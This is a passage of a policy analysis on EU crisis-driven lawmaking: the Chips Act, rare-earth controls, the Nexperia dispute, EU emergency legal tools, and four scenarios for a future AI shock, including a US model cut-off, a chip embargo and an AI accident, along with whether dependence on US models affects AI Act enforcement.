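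The EU also set a target of 20% of world chip production by value by 2030. The auditors call this "very unlikely" and cite a forecast of 11.7%. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament, forecasts that the EU's share of manufacturing capacity will stay at about 8%. European capacity should grow by 38% by 2030, but the rest of the world is expanding just as fast. In September 2025 all 27 governments called the target "unrealistic and too broad".

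The auditors partly blamed haste. The Commission skipped the usual impact assessment and never fully analysed why a similar 2013 strategy had missed its target. A crisis can therefore get a law passed quickly but also make it worse, as happened with the Data Retention Directive.

The European Chips Act announced at least €43 billion of investment, but most of the public money comes from national budgets, and the Commission is responsible for only about a tenth of it. By late 2025 the Commission had approved subsidies for 11 projects worth more than €32 billion in public and private money, and yearly investment was about five times its earlier level. Little of this helps with AI. When the auditors checked, only two of the planned plants would have made the most advanced chips, and the company behind them had put both on hold.

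The chip shortage led the EU to create binding powers and a body to use them, with mostly national funding. The Commission already wants to replace the Chips Act, which will be five years old in September 2028.

### Rare earths and Nexperia

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and weapons. Some European car suppliers had to stop production lines. In October China announced much wider controls, then, after a truce with Washington, suspended them for a year.

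The EU already had the Critical Raw Materials Act, in force since 2024. It sets 2030 targets for mining, processing and recycling in Europe, but the EU has few means of enforcing them. The EU's main response to the Chinese controls was RESourceEU, an action plan of December 2025. The plan promised €3 billion of support within a year and a centre to organise joint purchases and stockpiles, and the Commission proposed some narrow amendments to the 2024 law. These measures go beyond added procedure, but they do much less than the Chips Act.

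The Nexperia dispute was shorter. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech since 2019, makes simple chips that go into almost every car. In late September 2025 the Dutch government invoked an emergency law to take control of the company, according to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. For a year, Nexperia could not move parts of the business, dismiss executives or make other major decisions without the government's consent, the trade publication Just Auto reported.

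China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries soon warned of production stoppages. The crisis eased in November, when China allowed some exports again and the Dutch government suspended its order. A Dutch court later ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been managed and kept its own interim measures in place, according to the law firm CMS.

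The EU had almost no part in the dispute. The law used was Dutch, and the Commission did not propose activating the crisis stage of the Chips Act. A week into the dispute, the European Council on Foreign Relations commentary *When the chips are down* described the EU and its governments as "mainly playing defence". The Commission could not make companies disclose their stocks because, as its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) acknowledges, it has no binding way to get such information outside a formally declared crisis.

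The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* proposal, published on 3 June 2026, would partly close this gap. After issuing an alert, the Commission could request information from individual companies, except those already sharing data through a new industry platform. The Commission also promises a blueprint by mid-2027 for handling chip crises. The proposal cites the Nexperia dispute as one reason for the revision, but the dispute did not start it. All 27 governments had asked for a new Chips Act on 29 September 2025, the day before the Dutch order. The dispute probably did little more than strengthen the case for the new information powers.

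The three cases fit the idea that a shock's costs have to last for it to change the rules. The chip shortage lasted about two years and led to a law, while the rare-earth controls eased after some months and led mainly to a plan. The Nexperia dispute lasted a few weeks and added an argument for a bill that was already coming. But the cases differ in more than duration. Europe had chip companies that wanted subsidies, but hardly any rare-earth industry to lobby for them.

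### Preparing before the crisis

The auditors found that the Chips Act's crisis tools were not ready. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that such preparation matters a great deal in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House. They expect little binding international cooperation on AI until a crisis makes inaction too damaging, and argue that what the crisis then produces depends largely on the institutions, experts and monitoring already in place.

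The evidence for this comes from desk research and interviews about three crises. After the 2008 financial crash, central banks and finance ministries already had the tools to act. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government then centralised its handling of cyber crises. The attack changed very little internationally because no institution had the authority to act.

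The study uses Covid-19 as a warning that a severe, global crisis may not lead to strong international rules. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, governments argued about the origin of the virus, and countries competed for vaccines. Important parts of the later Pandemic Agreement are not binding.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that governments should prepare for an AI crisis now. They recommend drafting agreements in advance and giving public AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. Their best example of early drafting is a 2016 deal to phase down a group of greenhouse gases. A full draft had existed for years before governments agreed to it.

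Three cases cannot show how much of the difference came from preparation. The study lists two other advantages in the 2008 crash, which hit all the major economies at once and had a cause that experts understood. Preparation is also easy to see in hindsight. The World Health Organization was almost 70 years older than Britain's cyber centre, yet the study treats the centre as the stronger institution because of how it performed. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the cases for the variety of the responses and say the chapter is not a comprehensive audit.

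The EU's response to Covid-19 also fits the claim poorly, because its leaders agreed on the recovery fund within months although the EU had little in place beforehand. Preparation probably improves the speed and quality of a response more than it increases its size.

### The emergency tools already in law

The EU already has three tools that it could use in an AI crisis.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU retaliate against a country that uses trade or investment to force a change in European policy. The Commission investigates for up to about four months, and the Council then decides by qualified majority whether the pressure counts as coercion. If talks fail, the Commission can impose countermeasures, including tariffs, limits on services and exclusion from public contracts. Under these deadlines, about six months can pass before any countermeasure,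 ten times as long as the June cut-off lasted.

The definition is another obstacle, because it requires a foreign government to be trying to make the EU or a member state do something or stop doing something. The June order demanded nothing of Europe. A cut-off meant to stop the Commission from fining an American company would qualify. But the EU may not act even in a clear case. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, to get his way over Greenland. The EU discussed using the instrument but did not start the procedure before he withdrew the threat.

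The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, a response to the border closures and export bans of 2020, has applied since 29 May 2026, two weeks before the June order. In a crisis that disrupts trade between member states, the Council can declare an emergency. Governments then face tighter limits on blocking goods, services and workers from other member states, and the Commission can buy on their behalf and ask companies to prioritise certain orders. The act does not cover semiconductors, which have their own rules. In a long AI cut-off, the act might help stop a country from reserving its data centres for its own users, but it was designed for shortages of goods, and nobody has tested it on computing services.

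Article 122 is the most flexible of the three. During a long cut-off, the Council could use it to lend governments money for data centres or to share out scarce computing power, much as it asked countries to save gas in 2022. But such measures would probably have to be temporary, so permanent ones would still need an ordinary law.

### Four scenarios

The table applies the six conditions drawn from older crises to four possible shocks in the next two years or so, to give a rough forecast. In the long cut-off, the US government withholds the leading American models from Europe for at least a year. In the chip embargo, American export controls or a conflict around Taiwan stop advanced chips from reaching Europe. In the accident or attack, an AI system plays a clear part in killing people or disabling essential services in Europe.

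| Condition | Brief loss of US models | Loss of a year or more | Chip embargo | Serious accident or attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Costs last and most states share them | No: over within weeks | Yes: companies in every state use the models | Yes: nearly all advanced chips are imported | Partly: severe, but perhaps in only a few states |
| 2. No cheap national way out | No: users switch models | Partly: open models exist, and states could make their own deals with Washington | Yes: a chip plant takes four to five years to build | Partly: national regulators and police can do some of the work |
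| 3. An EU body is able to act | No: none can restore access | Partly: the EU has supercomputers but no leading model | Partly: crisis tools exist, but few plants to use them on | Yes: the AI Office can restrict a model |
| 4. Usable legal basis or open bill | Yes: CADA | Yes: CADA and Article 122 | Yes: Chips Act 2.0 | Yes: the market power behind the AI Act |
| 5. Agreement on what went wrong | Partly: some would see another mishap | Partly: some would say EU rules provoked it | Yes: the dependence is well documented | Partly: the model, its user or the victim's security could be at fault |
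| 6. Domestic politics allow it | Yes: few voters would object | Partly: joint debt is divisive | Partly: a few states would get most of the plants | Yes: frightened voters want protection |

These scores are judgments, and adding them up would be misleading because condition 2 has the strongest evidence behind it. Some scores could change soon, because condition 4 will be harder to meet in the first three columns once CADA and Chips Act 2.0 have passed or failed.

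A second brief loss of access to foreign models would probably lead to more procedure, such as a stricter version of the blueprint for access to them. But it would be harder to call the order a one-off mistake the second time, so the loss might win votes for an amendment to CADA that favours suppliers no foreign government can switch off.

If the EU lost access for a year or more, the biggest unknown would be whether its governments would act together. The US has put member states into different groups before, in its chip rule of January 2025. If it offered access to only some of them, those governments would have little reason to pay for a European alternative. Most companies could cope if open models stayed only a few months behind the best American ones. The gap would matter more in cybersecurity, where attackers may have models a year newer than the defenders'.

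A chip embargo meets the conditions best. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Commission's impact assessment cites an estimate that a conflict there could cost about a tenth of world GDP. An embargo would do damage more slowly than losing access to AI models, because chips already in European data centres would keep working. The proposed Chips Act 2.0 sets two tests for declaring a crisis, and the law firm Freshfields (2026) thinks an export blockade could arguably meet both. Euronews (2026) reports that the draft would then let the Commission arrange joint purchases and seek priority orders from subsidised plants. But joint purchasing does little if nobody is selling, and the Commission does not expect even pilot production at the advanced plant it wants until 2030–2033. An embargo would therefore probably lead to lasting subsidies and powers that came too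 late to help in the crisis.

The Netherlands also has leverage that the table leaves out. ASML is the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips, so an American embargo on Europe would carry risks for American chipmakers too. The Dutch government, not the Commission, decides most export licences for those machines.

A serious accident or attack is most likely to change the AI Act itself. Mad cow disease led to a food law, and the Paris attacks revived the bill on passenger records. The AI Office already has powers over the largest models, and new duties for their developers would place little burden on governments. But if attackers had used an open model that anyone can download, the AI Office could not recall the copies, and stricter duties on American companies would not address the cause. Governments might impose them anyway, because those companies are the ones they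 can regulate.

### What would count against each view

The "failing forward" theory predicts that the weak measures of 2026 will fail in a later crisis and that governments will then strengthen them. After a long cut-off, for example, governments might turn the voluntary blueprint into a binding duty to keep essential services running, backed by common funding. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a cut-off of a year or more in which the blueprint plainly failed, followed by five years without any new EU power or fund. A brief cut-off would be a poor test because the theory applies to large crises in which reversing integration would be damaging.

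If crises mostly add procedure, all four shocks should lead to new coordination groups, and any emergency measures should expire. In a long cut-off, the hardest decision would be how to share out scarce computing power, which resembles the dispute over sharing out asylum seekers. On this view, governments would keep capacity for their own users or make separate deals with Washington. A binding scheme for sharing computing power that governments still obeyed five years later would be strong evidence against this view. Postfunctionalism supports this prediction less than it did for asylum in 2015, since few voters regard data centres as part of their national identity.

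If the kind of crisis decides the outcome, different shocks should have different results. A brief loss of access to AI models should add only procedure, a chip embargo should lead to common money or new powers, and a serious accident should lead to stricter rules. A large permanent EU fund created because of a cut-off of a few weeks would be evidence against this view, as would a long embargo that led only to strategies. The prediction for a long loss of access to models is less clear, because only part of what four of the six conditions require would be present. The scores suggest that Europe would spend much more on computing power, mostly from national budgets, but would still have no leading model of its own.

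A serious accident would not distinguish well between these views. Failing forward and the kind-of-crisis view both predict stricter rules, and new rules would also fit the sceptical view as long as no money or command moved to Brussels. The long cut-off is the best test because the three views' predictions differ most there.

### More money or different rules

The EU could spend more on European AI without changing how it regulates AI, or the reverse, though much of the debate after June treated the two as one outcome. The Chips Act raised investment but left most product rules unchanged. The ban on nudification apps changed the rules at almost no cost, and the Digital Omnibus loosened rules without funding any data centres.

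Different shocks also tend to produce different outcomes. If a supplier cuts Europe off, regulation can do little to help, and the obvious remedy is to find or build another source. A cut-off therefore gives little reason to expect a stricter AI Act. New rules are the obvious remedy when a product harms people, but such an accident gives little reason to expect a European rival to Anthropic.

Investment and regulation can still affect each other. On 30 November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI asked the Commission for more investment, simpler rules and faster certification, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The lighter regulation is meant to make the investment more effective. Public investment can also give governments a reason to favour lighter rules. France softened its position on the AI Act in 2023 after Mistral was founded,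 and a European fund with large stakes in AI companies would give the Commission a similar interest in the companies it supervises.

A group of experts recommends a different course in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), published after the June order. They think Europe needs guaranteed access to the most capable models and could get it by buying from abroad or building its own. They concentrate on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Agreements with companies and Washington would guarantee this access for less money and might require no change in the rules. But Europe would have to rely on the US government to honor any guarantee it gave, and the EU asked Washington for one in June without success.

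### Would dependence weaken the AI Act?

Europe's need for American models could make the Commission more cautious. Its strongest sanction is to restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The more hospitals and banks rely on that model, the more the sanction would hurt Europeans, and both the company and Washington know this. Companies can also withhold products themselves. In 2024 Meta kept some of its newer AI models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. In 2026 the Commission was asking Anthropic for access to Mythos while preparing to supervise the company, and needing that access may make it slower to open a case.

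Dependence could also give the Commission a reason to examine models more closely. In June, Europeans had to rely on accounts from the US government, Anthropic and outside researchers to judge how dangerous Fable 5 was. If the AI Office had tested the model itself, it could have formed its own view and told hospitals and banks whether the risk was real. Flaws in a model also matter more when essential services depend on it. Anthropic let ENISA test Mythos 5 under an agreement that the company could presumably end, but under the AI Act, a company that wants to sell in Europe risks a fine if it refuses an evaluation.

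Under other digital laws, the Commission has enforced the rules despite US pressure, but with small fines. In April 2025, while Washington was threatening tariffs, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. The maximum is 10% of worldwide turnover, and Apple's fine was about 0.1%. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, and the US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. A threat to withdraw a service that Europe needs, which nobody made in these cases, might deter the Commission more than threats to trade and travel.

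Dependence on American AI may lead the EU to inspect models more but penalise companies less. Testing a model is a small burden on the company and gives Washington little to object to, whereas a large fine or a ban invites retaliation. An early case in which the Commission evaluates a leading American model under Article 92 against the company's wishes would support the idea that dependence strengthens enforcement. If the Commission instead finds a serious breach and settles for voluntary promises while the company controls access to its newest model, fear of losing access would be the more likely explanation for the leniency.
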